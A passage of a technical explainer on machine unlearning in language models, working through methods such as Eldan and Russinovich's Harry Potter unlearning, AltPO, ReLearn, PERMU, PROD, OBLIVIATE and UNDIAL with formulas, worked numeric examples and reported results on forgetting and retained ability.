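The first way starts by making the problem worse. Eldan and Russinovich trained a copy of the model further on the books and on synthetic posts and articles about them, about 3.1 million tokens in all. This *reinforced model* drifts towards Harry Potter even without a cue. It continues "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione, for example. Any word that becomes more likely in the reinforced model probably has something to do with the books, so the method lowers that word's score:

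$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{baseline}} - \alpha\,\text{ReLU}(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{baseline}})$$

Here $v$ stands for the *logits*, the scores that the model turns into probabilities. ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction.

In an example with invented logits and $\alpha = 2$, the baseline model gives "magic" a logit of 5.0 after the prompt "Harry Potter studies", and the reinforced model gives it 7.0. The generic logit for "magic" is 5.0 − 2 × (7.0 − 5.0) = 1.0. Both models give "art" 3.0, so its generic logit stays at 3.0, which is higher than the new value for "magic".

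The ReLU prevents a token's generic logit from rising just because its logit fell in the reinforced model. Suppose that "law" falls from 2.0 to 1.0 in the reinforced model only because "magic" has crowded it out. Without the ReLU, its generic logit would be 2.0 + 2 × 1.0 = 4.0, and "law" would become the top prediction. With the ReLU, it stays at 2.0.

This correction fails when the baseline model already predicts the books' content well. If the baseline ranks "Ron" first and "Hermione" second, and the reinforced model swaps them, the formula lowers "Hermione" and leaves "Ron" first. If a character's name already makes the right word almost certain, further training barely changes that word's score, so the formula subtracts almost nothing.

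The second way is to rename things. Eldan and Russinovich had GPT-4 list expressions peculiar to the books and suggest an ordinary substitute for each. The resulting dictionary had about 1,500 entries, including "Jon" for "Harry", "Skyball" for "Quidditch" and "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts". They then ran the baseline model on the renamed text and recorded its predictions, since "magic" is unlikely to follow "Jon studies".

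The full method replaces $v_{\text{baseline}}$ in the formula with the predictions from the renamed text, runs the reinforced model on the original text, and sets $\alpha$ to 5. The word with the highest generic logit becomes the training label. The model then takes the original text as input, with "Harry" and "Hogwarts" still in it, and learns to predict the generic labels. In a passage where the characters point their wands, the label after "They directed their" is "gaze".

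Eldan and Russinovich found that renaming made the model's writing inconsistent. If the text reads "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Harry'", the model sees "Harry" at the start but learns to answer "Jon" at the end. To address this, they used a loss mask that excluded a renamed expression from its second appearance onwards in each block of text. They also lowered the scores of substitutes for expressions that had already appeared.

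### What the first evaluation found

Eldan and Russinovich report that fine-tuning took about one GPU-hour, compared with 184,000 GPU-hours for the original training of Llama-2-7B. They measured the model's remaining knowledge of the Harry Potter books with a *familiarity* score. The model completed 300 prompts drawn from the books, and GPT-4 classified the completions. Completions containing names or details unique to the books counted five times as much as those that only introduced wizards or fantasy themes unprompted. Familiarity fell from 0.290 to 0.040 after 20 training steps and to 0.007 after 120. The probability of "magic" after "Harry Potter studies" fell from 0.22 to zero.

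General ability declined only slightly over the same 120 steps. Accuracy fell from 44.0% to 41.4% on a set of school science questions and from 66.3% to 65.7% on WinoGrande, a test of common sense.

Both parts of the method mattered. The reinforced model alone reduced familiarity only modestly and had no effect on prompts like "Harry Potter's best friends are". Renaming alone could reach the same low familiarity as the full method, but it reduced general ability more, with the science score falling to 40%. In a later rerun consistent with this result, Wang, Jing and colleagues applied the reinforced-model correction to TOFU without the renaming, and the model's answers still overlapped with the correct ones by 96.8%. That test left out the more effective part, so it provides little evidence about the full method.

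Eldan and Russinovich also reported leaks. When asked for famous fictional schools, the treated model still listed Hogwarts, though it attributed the school to a "Harry Hex" series. It could still produce the books' insult for wizards with non-magical parents. The researchers released the model and invited others to find more leaks.

### What later tests recovered

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) accepted the invitation to test this method in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. They noted that the familiarity score is unusually favorable to it, since a model can only score high by writing Harry Potter terms, which the training teaches it to avoid. By that score, the forgetting held up fairly well. The treated model scored 77% lower than the original, and still scored lower when the prompts were in Spanish or Russian. Telling the original Llama-2 to act as if it didn't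 know about Harry Potter also lowered its score, but by less.

The results were different on other tasks. The treated model did slightly better than the original on short-answer trivia about the books, and the gap between them was small on questions with two options. Lynch and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, to identify the right option from the model's internal activations. For easy questions, the probes were equally accurate on both models.

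The training data probably explains much of this. The model learned new continuations for passages of prose, which look quite different from quiz questions. A model can stop writing "Hogwarts" in a story and still use what it knows to choose between two answers.

Lynch and colleagues also brought back some of the story-writing behaviour. Putting the first few lines of the first book in the prompt raised familiarity. Training the model on 8,000 sentences, about a tenth of the text of the books, raised it almost to the level of the original Llama-2. By the definitions used so far, the method suppressed knowledge of the books rather than removing it. As a side effect, the method also made the model less familiar with English mythology and with the production of the Harry Potter films.

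### Raising the new answer and lowering the old one

One explanation for the surviving knowledge is that training on a new answer has little effect on the old one. Cross-entropy pushes the target word's score up in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is that word's probability. Gradient ascent has the same factor but pushes the score down. Cross-entropy also pushes every other word's score down in proportion to that word's own probability. Both of its pushes weaken as the new word becomes more likely.

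Suppose that the model's scores after "Ji-Yeon Park was born in" are 6 for Seoul, 1 for Busan and 0 for Lima, which gives Seoul a probability of 0.99. The developer then trains the model on "Lima". If the updates acted directly on the scores, the scores would at one point be 2.0 for Seoul, 0.7 for Busan and 4.3 for Lima, giving probabilities of 0.09, 0.02 and 0.89. The model now answers "Lima", but it still gives Seoul nearly four times the probability of Busan. More training doesn't reverse their order, because each update lowers the less likely word's score by less. Real updates change parameters that many words share, so the result is less tidy, but the loss has no term that specifically targets Seoul.

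*Alternate preference optimization* (AltPO) therefore works on both answers. The developer collects several plausible alternatives to the correct answer, such as other birthplaces. Training then raises the probability of the alternatives and lowers that of the original. *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024) compared this with three simpler options:

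- Training only on the alternatives, which is close to what Eldan and Russinovich did, did not remove the knowledge the model already had.
- Only lowering the original answer, as NPO does, could leave the model unable to write coherent replies about the forgotten subject.
- Pairing the original answer with a stock "I don't know" did more damage to the model's general usefulness than pairing it with alternatives that fit the question.

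The third comparison probably reflects how much training has to change the model. When asked where someone was born, the model already gives many cities some probability. It is much less likely to give the same stock sentence in reply to every question, so learning to do that takes larger changes, which can also affect its replies to questions it should still answer. The drawback of AltPO is that it trains the model to state things that are false.

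### Rewriting the forget set

A vague replacement answer can avoid both revealing private information and stating something false. *ReLearn* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to rewrite each question and answer in the forget set. One example concerns the email address of Isabella Marquez, an invented person. The new answer is that people can reach her through "conventional electronic communication channels", which is true but does not reveal the address.

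ReLearn first writes four kinds of variation on each question: changing the wording, adding a setting, adding noise, and changing the logic, for instance by asking for the parts of an address instead of the whole. It writes a vague answer to each variation, and a language model checks the answers for private details and sends failures back for rewriting. ReLearn then cuts each safe answer in two to make sentence-completion exercises, so that the model learns the new behaviour for completions as well as questions. It adds an equal amount of ordinary questions and answers to protect general ability.

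The model trains on all of this data with ordinary cross-entropy. A second cross-entropy term covers the retain set, and a KL term keeps the model's predictions on that set close to the original ones. No term in the loss explicitly lowers the probability of the old answer.

Xu and colleagues scored an answer as forgotten if it contradicted the correct answer or left out most of its key names and details. They scored an answer as retained if it covered enough of those details without contradicting the correct answer. The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B on KnowUnDo, a benchmark of simulated private data. GPT-4o rated fluency from 1 to 5.

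| Method | Forgotten | Retained | Fluency on the forget set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 2% | 98% | 4.90 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 100% | 7% | 1.01 |
| NPO with retain loss | 98% | 40% | 1.12 |
| NPO with KL term | 80% | 29% | 4.65 |
| ReLearn | 85% | 74% | 4.94 |

The perfect forgetting score for gradient ascent is misleading because the model trained with it repeated the word "at" 128 times when asked for the email address. The NPO model gave the address with one letter wrong, but its ROUGE-L score was only 0.09, as if it had forgotten nearly everything.

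On TOFU, ReLearn forgot 85% and retained 89%, while NPO with a retain loss forgot 95% and retained 47%. NPO did much worse in this comparison than in its developers' own experiments, so the settings may not have suited it. The damage also seems to have been local, since the model trained with gradient ascent scored 44.2% on the MMLU test of general knowledge, compared with 45.2% for the untreated model.

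ReLearn was less fragile than the other methods in two tests. Storing the weights at lower precision reduced forgetting from 88% to 72% for NPO and from 93% to 84% for gradient ascent, but ReLearn's barely changed, from 72% to 73%. A prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions reduced NPO's forgetting from 99% to 90%, while ReLearn's rose from 87% to 93%.

These results seem to conflict with the finding that new answers alone aren't enough. One difference is that ReLearn covers many wordings and formats, so fewer questions fall outside the training data. Xu and colleagues also scored only what the model wrote, which doesn't detect an address that has become the model's second most likely answer. They examined the model's layers in one case, the mailing address of an invented person named Carlos Rivera. The original model's layers moved towards "Colombia", where he lives, while the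 ReLearn model's layers held only general words such as "address" and "located". This is encouraging, but it is a single example, and they did not retrain the model to see how quickly the facts return.

The method also takes more preparation than gradient ascent. For KnowUnDo, a large language model processed about 1.1 million tokens and generated 310,000, and rewriting and training took four hours.

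### Blurring the subject's name

Eldan and Russinovich got generic predictions by replacing names. PERMU, the method that Wang, Jing and colleagues propose, instead blurs the name inside the model. Before the first layer, a model turns each token into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. PERMU adds random noise to the embeddings of certain tokens, so that the model can still read the shape of the question but can no longer tell whom it is about. (Masked diffusion models allow a related trick, in which the developer masks the prompt.)

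PERMU first works out which tokens to blur. It measures how strongly the loss reacts to a small change in each token's embedding. The measure is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the gradient, which for a single token is just the squared length of that gradient:

$$\lambda_i = \left\| \nabla_{x_i} J \right\|^2$$

The method blurs the 40% of tokens with the highest values. On the three datasets tested, words that name the subject had values roughly 1.9 to 2.6 times as high as other words. A faster version therefore skips calculating the values and blurs the subject's name directly.

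The next step runs the model twice, on the clean text $x$ and on the blurred text $x'$, and subtracts a little of the clean prediction from the blurred one:

$$p_{\text{target}} = p(y \mid x') - C\,p(y \mid x)$$

Wang, Jing and colleagues set $C$ to 0.1. Suppose the clean run gives "Seoul" a probability of 0.9 and "a" 0.01, while the blurred run gives them 0.05 and 0.20. The targets are then −0.04 for "Seoul" and about 0.20 for "a", which isn't a true distribution because one value is negative. In PERMU's cross-entropy loss, as written, the negative target acts like weak gradient ascent on "Seoul", while the positive targets train the model toward what it should predict instead. Like AltPO, PERMU thus trains the model toward a replacement and against the old answer. It also trains against aliases and near-synonyms to the extent that the clean run made them likely.

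PERMU lowered the average probability of the correct answers to 39.0% when the task was to forget 5% of TOFU's authors. The best of the 13 other methods reached 78.7%, and the retrained reference 14.6%. For reworded questions, the probability was 31.6% with PERMU, 53.4% with the best other method and 12.3% with the reference. PERMU also had the highest average score for remaining abilities, but its ROUGE-L score on the fictional authors the model was meant to keep was 82.8%, compared with 91.6% for the reference and over 90% for most other methods.

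PERMU had more trouble with questions that only imply the forgotten fact. Wang, Jing and colleagues tested this with a 1.3-billion-parameter model and a set of real-world facts. If the model should forget that Prince William is Prince Charles's son, it should also fail to name William's father, recognise Charles under his full name, or give the birthday of Charles's son. The table uses ROUGE-L to show how much of the correct answer still appeared.

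| Question | PERMU | Retrained reference |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed (William's father) | 74.0% | 50.4% |
| Other name for the subject | 86.5% | 50.4% |
| One further step (the son's birthday) | 85.6% | 49.1% |

For other names, instructing the untreated model to pretend ignorance lowered the score further, to 64.8%. Obscuring a name in the training text evidently doesn't block every way the model can retrieve the fact.

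The full version is also slow. It took 156 seconds per training step, compared with 23 for gradient ascent with a KL term. The faster version took 24 seconds and did about as well on TOFU.

### Resetting part of the model and repairing it

The replacement can also come from ordinary text, so no one has to write it. In *Leverage Unlearning to Sanitize LLMs*, Boutet and Magnana (2025) consider a hospital that wants to share a model it has trained on patient records. Their method, SANI, needs the original training data and a blacklist of names and other identifying terms.

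SANI first resets half of the neurons in the model's last layer at random. Boutet and Magnana expect this to disturb fine details but not the general knowledge in earlier layers. SANI then trains the model again on the same data, but never with a blacklisted term as the word to predict. For a BERT model, it blanks out only other words, so a patient's name can appear around a blank but never in it. For GPT-2, it replaces each blacklisted term with a padding token and leaves that token out of the loss.

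The experiments used models with 110 and 124 million parameters and 928 hospital discharge summaries, with realistic false names in place of the patients' own. The privacy score runs from 0, if the model predicts every identifying term, to 1, if it predicts none. One pass through the data raised the BERT model's score by about 0.3. After 13 passes, which took a fifth of the computation used for the original fine-tuning, the score was close to 1, and the model predicted other words as well as before. Without the reset, continuing the careful training raised the score by about 0.2 after the first pass and never brought it as close to 1. GPT-2 followed the same pattern but predicted other words less well, because the padding had removed some of its context.

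In a second test, the blacklist held 380 terms from a large collection of self-published books. A BERT model's predictions of these terms fell from 470,000 to 60,000 after one pass and to 30,000 after two. Nearly all of this drop came from terms that appear often in the books. The model predicted the rarest terms slightly more often than before. Boutet and Magnana suggest that suppressing the common terms left more probability for the rare ones. This is a serious weakness for privacy, because a rare term may be the patient's name that needs protecting.

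The test also counted only the model's top-ranked prediction at each position, so a name ranked second would count as removed. The earlier layers, which SANI does not reset, may still hold the information the model needs to recover that name.

### Reconstructing a text from its masked version

A next-token model trained on a new fact, such as "Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*", often can't name the director when given the film's title. This failure to infer "B is A" after learning "A is B" is called the *reversal curse*. An obvious explanation is that the title hasn't appeared yet when the model predicts "Daphne", so the model isn't trained to produce the name from the title.

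Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Data-Efficiency Gap Between Autoregressive and Masked Diffusion LLMs*, give the model that practice without changing its design. In their method, *masked fine-tuning*, the prompt contains a text with random words blanked out and an instruction to restore it, and the model learns to write the full text. Each time, the developer picks the share of words to blank out at random from between 5% and 95%. A loss mask restricts the training to the restored text and its end marker.

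The model still generates text from left to right. But if "Daphne" is masked in the prompt and the title of her film is visible, the model has to predict her name from the title. In another round, the title may be masked instead, with her name left visible.

Pan and colleagues tested this on 100 invented biographies and on 94 Wikipedia articles about events of 2025, which the models hadn't seen. Forward questions follow the order of the text, for example by asking for a person's birth city. Backward questions reverse that order, for example by asking who fits a list of details. The table shows what share of the correct answer's words appeared in the model's answer. All rows but the last are for Llama-3.1-8B.

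| Training | Biographies, forward | Biographies, backward | Wikipedia, forward | Wikipedia, backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.0% | 16.4% | 12.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 12.1% | 0.2% | 37.7% | 28.2% |
| Ordinary, with paraphrases | 96.2% | 0.1% | 68.5% | 39.6% |
| Masked fine-tuning | 97.1% | 59.8% | 98.0% | 93.0% |
| Masked diffusion model (LLaDA-8B) | 89.2% | 69.6% | 90.8% | 77.8% |

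Paraphrases helped with forward questions but not with backward ones on the biographies, where every paraphrase kept the original order. On Wikipedia, paraphrases that also reordered the information raised the backward score to 62.8%. Masked fine-tuning without paraphrases scored much higher than that. Adding paraphrases to masked fine-tuning helped with backward questions about the biographies but lowered both Wikipedia scores.

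Two controls suggest that the advantage comes from the masked text. It disappeared when Pan and colleagues filled the prompt with random tokens, and the model learned nothing when they left the text unmasked, because it could copy the text. The main drawback is that each training step takes roughly twice as much computing, since the model reads each text twice. The method's results are also uneven. On short invented descriptions that began with the name, it reached 94.9% on backward questions but only 65.8% on forward ones.

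### Whether a new fact displaces the old one

Pan and colleagues tested masked fine-tuning on adding facts and improving mathematical skill, but not on changing a fact the model already knew. The models knew nothing about the invented people and little about the events, so there were no old answers to replace. The method hasn't yet been shown to make a model that knows Ji-Yeon Park was born in Seoul answer "Lima" instead.

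A correction that works in both directions could plausibly help, because it should hold up under more kinds of questions than one that works only in the order of the text. It could also update answers to questions like "Which people were born in Lima?", which ordinary fine-tuning would probably leave unchanged.

But learning the new link in both directions doesn't break the old one. The new text never mentions Seoul, so nothing in it trains the model to leave Ji-Yeon Park out when someone asks who was born there. The model may name her for both cities. Even on the forward question, the earlier calculation suggests that Seoul could remain the second-ranked answer, and a change of wording might bring it back. The evidence from AltPO and the Harry Potter trivia also suggests that training on new answers changes a model's output more readily than the knowledge stored in it.

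An experiment could check this by using masked fine-tuning to replace a fact the model already knows, then asking about both cities in both directions. It would also record where "Seoul" ranks among the model's predictions and compare that with its rank in a second model, trained the same way but with an added loss that lowers the probability of "Seoul". If "Seoul" ranked equally low in both models, masked fine-tuning alone would have displaced the old fact. Otherwise, a developer who wants the old fact gone would also have to train against it or directly edit the weights that store it.

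## Training a next-token model on the masked words

A written substitute such as "Lima" trains the model towards a single word. The developer can instead take the model's own predictions at a chosen position, lower the probability of the unwanted word, and train the model to match the result. This *target distribution* covers the whole vocabulary, so it specifies how much the unwanted word's probability should fall and which words should become more likely.

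### One prediction and four ways to treat it

Suppose a model completes "Ji-Yeon Park was born in" with one of four cities, giving Seoul a probability of 0.90, Busan 0.06, Taipei 0.03 and Lagos 0.01. The table shows the target for each treatment of "Seoul".

| Treatment | Seoul | Busan | Taipei | Lagos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the loss at this position | none | none | none | none |
| Block Seoul and rescale the rest | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
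| Lower Seoul's logit by 3 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Make every word equally likely | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Skipping the loss gives the model no target here, so a model that already knows the fact will still answer "Seoul".

The other three treatments can share one loss. With $q_t(w)$ for the target probability of word $w$ at position $t$, $p_\theta$ for the current model's probability and $m_t$ for the loss mask, it is

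$$L_{\text{target}} = -\sum_t m_t \sum_w q_t(w) \log p_\theta(w \mid x_{<t})$$

The push on each word's score is $q_t(w) - p_\theta(w)$. Under blocking, the first push is −0.90 for Seoul and +0.54 for Busan. Once Seoul's probability has fallen to 0.01, the push on it is only −0.01, and it reaches zero when the model matches the target. Under gradient ascent, the push grows as the word's probability falls. The blocking loss in this example starts at 3.20 and has a minimum of 0.90, where training can stop.

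Blocking a word or lowering its logit also preserves the relative probabilities of the other words, so Busan stays twice as likely as Taipei. A uniform target discards these proportions and makes Lagos as likely as Busan.

### Blocking the original token

Preserving those proportions matters a great deal in computer code, where one wrong token can break a program. In *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) first tried gradient ascent, NPO and two methods that promote a stock reply. These made CodeLlama-7B forget about 90% of the unwanted code but also removed more than 60% of its general coding ability. Some treated models refused to write code, and others repeated line breaks or produced broken syntax.

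Their own method, PROD, blocks the original token and then trims the unlikely words. Let $p_0$ be the prediction of the untreated model, and let $S_t$ be the smallest set of words, excluding the original token, that holds at least 80% of the remaining probability. The target is

$$q_t(w) = \frac{p_0(w \mid x_{<t})}{\sum_{u \in S_t} p_0(u \mid x_{<t})} \quad \text{for } w \in S_t, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

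PROD uses this target in the cross-entropy loss above. In the four-city example, Busan and Taipei together have 90% of the probability left after Seoul is blocked, so the method drops Lagos and the target becomes 0.67 for Busan and 0.33 for Taipei. Without this trimming, blocking would make Lagos ten times as likely as before, and the same would happen to thousands of unsuitable tokens in a real vocabulary. Blocking has to come before trimming because Seoul alone has more than 80% of the original probability. Trimming first would leave only Seoul, and blocking would then leave nothing.

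Jiang and colleagues tested PROD on three kinds of code:

- 100 files from a public code collection, which stood in for copyrighted work. They first trained the model on these files to make sure it had memorised them.
- 1,916 samples of insecure code in eight programming languages.
- 3,449 samples that use functions from 252 software packages, where the model should forget the outdated functions and keep the current ones.

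HumanEval measured general ability by testing whether the code a model generated for a set of programming problems passed tests. A dominance score combined this measure with forgetting. The score rises with the share of competing results that a method matches or beats on both measures and beats on at least one.

| Task | PROD | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Copyrighted files | 0.418 | 0.153 (gradient ascent) |
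| Insecure code | 0.704 | 0.245 (NPO) |
| Outdated functions | 0.580 | 0.516 (NPO) |

PROD's lead is large on the first two tasks and small on outdated functions, where the text to forget is shortest. With every method, forgetting long passages damaged general ability the most. On the copyrighted files, PROD gave similar results with three other code models of about 7 billion parameters.

The team also gave each model the opening of a file it was meant to forget and compared its continuation with the original. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, PROD scored about 0.05 and every other method scored above 0.3. The comparison included only models that had kept at least 60% of their coding ability, so PROD's low score doesn't come from a model that can no longer write code. But the scale measures overlap in wording, so a model could score low and still contain information about how the file works.

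Variations of PROD's target show which parts of it matter. Trimming at 80% worked best, and no trimming gave the worst results. Giving the original token a negative target, which adds some gradient ascent, made the model collapse, and larger negative values made it collapse sooner. PERMU's target for the old answer can also be negative, but the PERMU paper reports no such collapse. Recomputing the target from the current model during training tended to reduce the output to the most frequent token, so PROD always computes the target from the untreated model's predictions.

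### Blocking a vocabulary and repairing the damage

PROD blocks only the token that comes next in the text. *OBLIVIATE* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2025) instead uses GPT-4o to list words associated with a subject, such as "Hermione" and "Hogsmeade", and blocks the whole list throughout the forget set. If the list contained both Seoul and Busan, the target in the example would be 0.75 for Taipei and 0.25 for Lagos.

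Their *masked loss* is the KL divergence of the model's prediction $p_\theta$ from the blocked distribution $q$:

$$L_{\text{masked}} = \sum_{x \in \text{forget set}} \sum_t \sum_w q_t(w) \log \frac{q_t(w)}{p_\theta(w \mid x_{<t})}$$

With a fixed target, this has the same gradient as cross-entropy. Xu and colleagues describe the blocking both as setting a word's probability to zero and as setting its logit to zero, so it is unclear which the method uses. Setting the logit to zero doesn't rule a word out, because many other words can have lower logits.

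The full loss adds two repair terms:

$$L = L_{\text{masked}} + 0.2\,L_{\text{distil}} + 0.7\,L_{\text{world}}$$

The *distillation loss* uses two teacher models. One has trained on documents that resemble the forget set but leave out its characters, places and events, and the other on documents in a different style. For each forget-set document $x_1$, the loss compares the model's logits $z_\theta$ with a teacher's logits $z_T$ on a paired document $x_2$:

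$$L_{\text{distil}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_1,x_2}\,\text{MSE}\big(z_\theta(x_1),\, z_T(x_2)\big)$$

MSE is the mean squared difference. Since $x_1$ is the text to forget, this term also suggests a replacement for its content. The *world-fact loss* is a cross-entropy that keeps the model's predictions on Wikipedia articles close to those of the untreated model $p_0$:

$$L_{\text{world}} = -\mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{Wikipedia}} \sum_t \sum_w p_0(w \mid x_{<t}) \log p_\theta(w \mid x_{<t})$$

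Xu and colleagues tested what the repair terms contribute by removing them in turn while making the chat version of Llama-2-7B forget the Harry Potter books. They measured knowledge of the books with four-option multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores 25%, and general knowledge with MMLU. GPT-4o rated fluency from 1 to 5.

| Loss | Harry Potter questions | MMLU | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
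| Untreated model | 37.6% | 46.4% | 4.02 |
| Masked loss only | 25.7% | 27.0% | 1.00 |
| Masked and world-fact | 24.7% | 40.4% | 4.09 |
| Masked and distillation | 25.0% | 44.2% | 3.37 |
| All three | 25.8% | 45.6% | 4.11 |

The masked loss alone is enough to make the model forget, but the resulting model scores close to chance on MMLU and cannot write coherently. Adding either repair term, distillation or the Wikipedia term, restores most of what was lost. The effects of the two terms are roughly the reverse of what the team intended. Distillation, which was added for fluency, does more for general knowledge, and the Wikipedia term does more for fluency.

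PROD has no such terms and still left the model usable, so blocking does not always cause this much damage. The length of the blocked list and PROD's trimming may explain part of the difference, but the two methods were tested on different models and data, so the results cannot separate these causes.

On the WMDP questions, OBLIVIATE lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 64.4% to 26.9% in biosecurity and from 44.3% to 24.3% in cybersecurity, while its MMLU accuracy fell from 58.5% to 56.1%. RMU lowered the WMDP scores to 30.5% and 27.3%, with MMLU at 57.5%, and took two minutes instead of 17. Further training on a tenth of the forget set partly reversed the unlearning, raising biosecurity accuracy to 49.2% for OBLIVIATE and 57.2% for RMU.

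The method did worse on small forget sets. TOFU uses a statistical test to compare the treated model with the retrained reference, and a value above 0.05 means the test found no significant difference between them. OBLIVIATE scored 0.94 after forgetting 10% of the authors, but 0.004 for 5% and less than 0.000001 for 1%.

### Lowering the logit

Blocking can be softened by subtracting a fixed amount from the original token's logit. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *UNDIAL*, call this amount $\gamma$. With $z_0$ for the untreated model's logits, their target and loss are

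$$q_t = \text{softmax}(z_{0,t} - \gamma\,e_{x_t}), \qquad L_{\text{UNDIAL}} = -\sum_t \sum_w q_t(w)\log p_\theta(w \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $e_{x_t}$ is 1 for the original token and 0 for every other token, and softmax turns logits into probabilities. The target stays fixed throughout training.

Subtracting $\gamma$ divides the odds of the original token by $e^\gamma$, which is about 20 when $\gamma$ is 3. This lowers the odds of Seoul from 9 to 1 to about 0.45 to 1, just enough to put it below Busan. The same setting has much less effect on a firmly memorised fact. If Seoul starts with a probability of 0.999, its target probability is still 0.98. Raising $\gamma$ to 10 takes Seoul from 0.90 to 0.0004, which is almost the same as blocking the token.

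Dong and colleagues tested these settings on GPT-Neo with 125 million parameters, using 200-token passages that the model was known to have memorised. *Extraction likelihood* measures how many three-token runs from the original passage reappear in the model's continuation. MAUVE measures how closely generated text resembles human writing, with 1 as the best score. The last column shows average accuracy on six tests of language understanding.

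| Method | Extraction likelihood | MAUVE | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 0.202 | 0.718 | 50.3% |
| UNDIAL, γ = 3 | 0.111 | 0.674 | 50.0% |
| UNDIAL, γ = 10 | 0.019 | 0.450 | 49.9% |
| UNDIAL, γ = 30 | 0.013 | 0.437 | 49.8% |
| NPO, weaker | 0.114 | 0.685 | 51.5% |
| NPO, stronger | 0.038 | 0.026 | 42.1% |

UNDIAL and NPO are about equal at the mild settings. UNDIAL does better at stronger forgetting settings, because NPO's writing quality collapses while UNDIAL's only declines. The results for 10 and 30 are nearly the same, as expected, because the target is already close to zero at 10. The understanding tests don't detect the decline in writing quality, so MAUVE is needed to measure it.

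They also made Llama-2-7B forget a collection of BBC news articles. UNDIAL used no retain set, but it balanced forgetting these articles with answering questions about others better than methods that trained on one. After repeated unlearning requests, the accuracy of the UNDIAL model on the other articles stayed above 40%, while that of models trained with the competing methods fell close to zero. Changing the learning rate or $\gamma$ did not make training unstable, though larger values of $\gamma$ did more damage to what the model was meant to keep.

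A variant applies the loss only to nouns or named entities. On the GPT-Neo passages, this gave a better balance between reducing extraction and preserving writing quality than training on every token. UNDIAL has no term that repairs damage elsewhere, so it depends more on choosing the right words for the loss.

### Maximum entropy

The targets so far start from the model's own guesses about the alternatives. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) objects to the usual aim of imitating a retrained reference, because no one can predict how that model would behave and imitating it may lead to invented facts. The proposed alternative is to make the model as uncertain as possible about each next token. Uncertainty is measured by *entropy*, which is highest when all words are equally likely:

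$$H(p_\theta) = -\sum_w p_\theta(w)\log p_\theta(w), \qquad L_{\text{entropy}} = -\sum_t m_t\,H\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)$$

In the four-city example, entropy would rise from 0.41 to its maximum of 1.39. The loss cannot diverge as it does in gradient ascent, because entropy has an upper limit.

Maximising entropy leads to the same target as cross-entropy with equal probabilities, but when the model is very confident, entropy barely responds to small changes in the scores. If Seoul starts with a probability of 0.90, the first push on its score is −0.28 with entropy and −0.65 with cross-entropy. If it starts at 0.999, the pushes are −0.008 and −0.75. Plain entropy training may therefore start slowly on the facts the model predicts most confidently.

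*Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (2025) uses a loss that shrinks the differences between logits directly, without first converting them to probabilities. This loss pushes the model towards uniform predictions, and its gradient does not vanish.

A uniform target would also make the model's next word nonsense almost every time, because each token in a real vocabulary of 32,000 would get a probability of about 0.00003. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) therefore applies the loss only to selected tokens, and raises entropy only among the words with the highest logits. If these were Seoul, Busan and Taipei, each would end up at about 0.33, with Lagos left at 0.01, so the answer would still be a plausible city.

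Some developers push entropy the other way. *Leak@k* (2025) describes a version of NPO with two added terms:

$$L = L_{\text{NPO}} + L_{\text{CE}} + \frac{\lambda}{m} \sum_{t=1}^{m} H\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)$$

Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy, $m$ is the length of the answer and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the entropy term. Minimising this loss concentrates the probability on a few words, so the unwanted answer is less likely to be sampled by chance. If the model instead gave equal probability to four cities, including Seoul, someone who asked ten times would have a 94% chance of seeing "Seoul" at least once.

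Whether low or high entropy is better depends on what counts as a leak. If any appearance of "Seoul" is a failure, low entropy is safer, as long as the probability is concentrated on another answer. But a reader can't tell which city is right from ten answers spread evenly over four cities, and a retrained reference model would also output "Seoul" quite often.

### When the target reveals the answer

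The same comparison with a retrained reference shows that blocking can reveal the word it suppresses. Suppose the reference would give Seoul a probability of 0.5. A model that matches the blocked target gives it zero, below even Lagos. Anyone who knows that the developer used blocking can then identify Seoul by asking the model to rank the four cities and picking the last one.

Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, make this objection and test it on models that take both images and text. They trained these models to forget invented people, using an NPO loss on the words that state each fact. To teach the model to say that it doesn't know, they also trained it towards the predictions of a frozen copy that has instructions to treat the information as unavailable. This copy may still complete a forgotten name once the first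 part is there, so they block the name in its predictions:

$$q_t(w) = \frac{p_T(w)\,\mathbf{1}[w \notin B_t]}{\sum_{u \notin B_t} p_T(u)}$$

Here $p_T$ is the frozen copy's prediction and $B_t$ is the set of blocked tokens. The set always includes the first token of each known form of the name. It includes a later token only if the preceding text matches the start of that form, which avoids blocking the same word piece elsewhere.

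Chen and colleagues then made the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model choose among four answers without letting it refuse. The correct answer came first in 15.8% of cases, second in 30.0%, third in 30.0% and last in 24.2%. Always picking the last answer therefore does no better than guessing. Even an attacker who saw these results and then chose the best fixed rule would be right 30.0% of the time, which is not significantly above the 25% expected from guessing.

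This is good evidence that their method avoids simple reversal, but the percentages are consistent with a set of 120 questions, which is too few to detect an advantage of a few points. Most of the forgetting came from the NPO loss, since accuracy rose to 50.0% without it. When they removed the blocking instead, the correct answer came first in 21.7% of cases. They treat the lower figure of 15.8% as better, but 21.7% is closer to chance, and so closer to their own standard of a ranking that reveals nothing about the correct answer.

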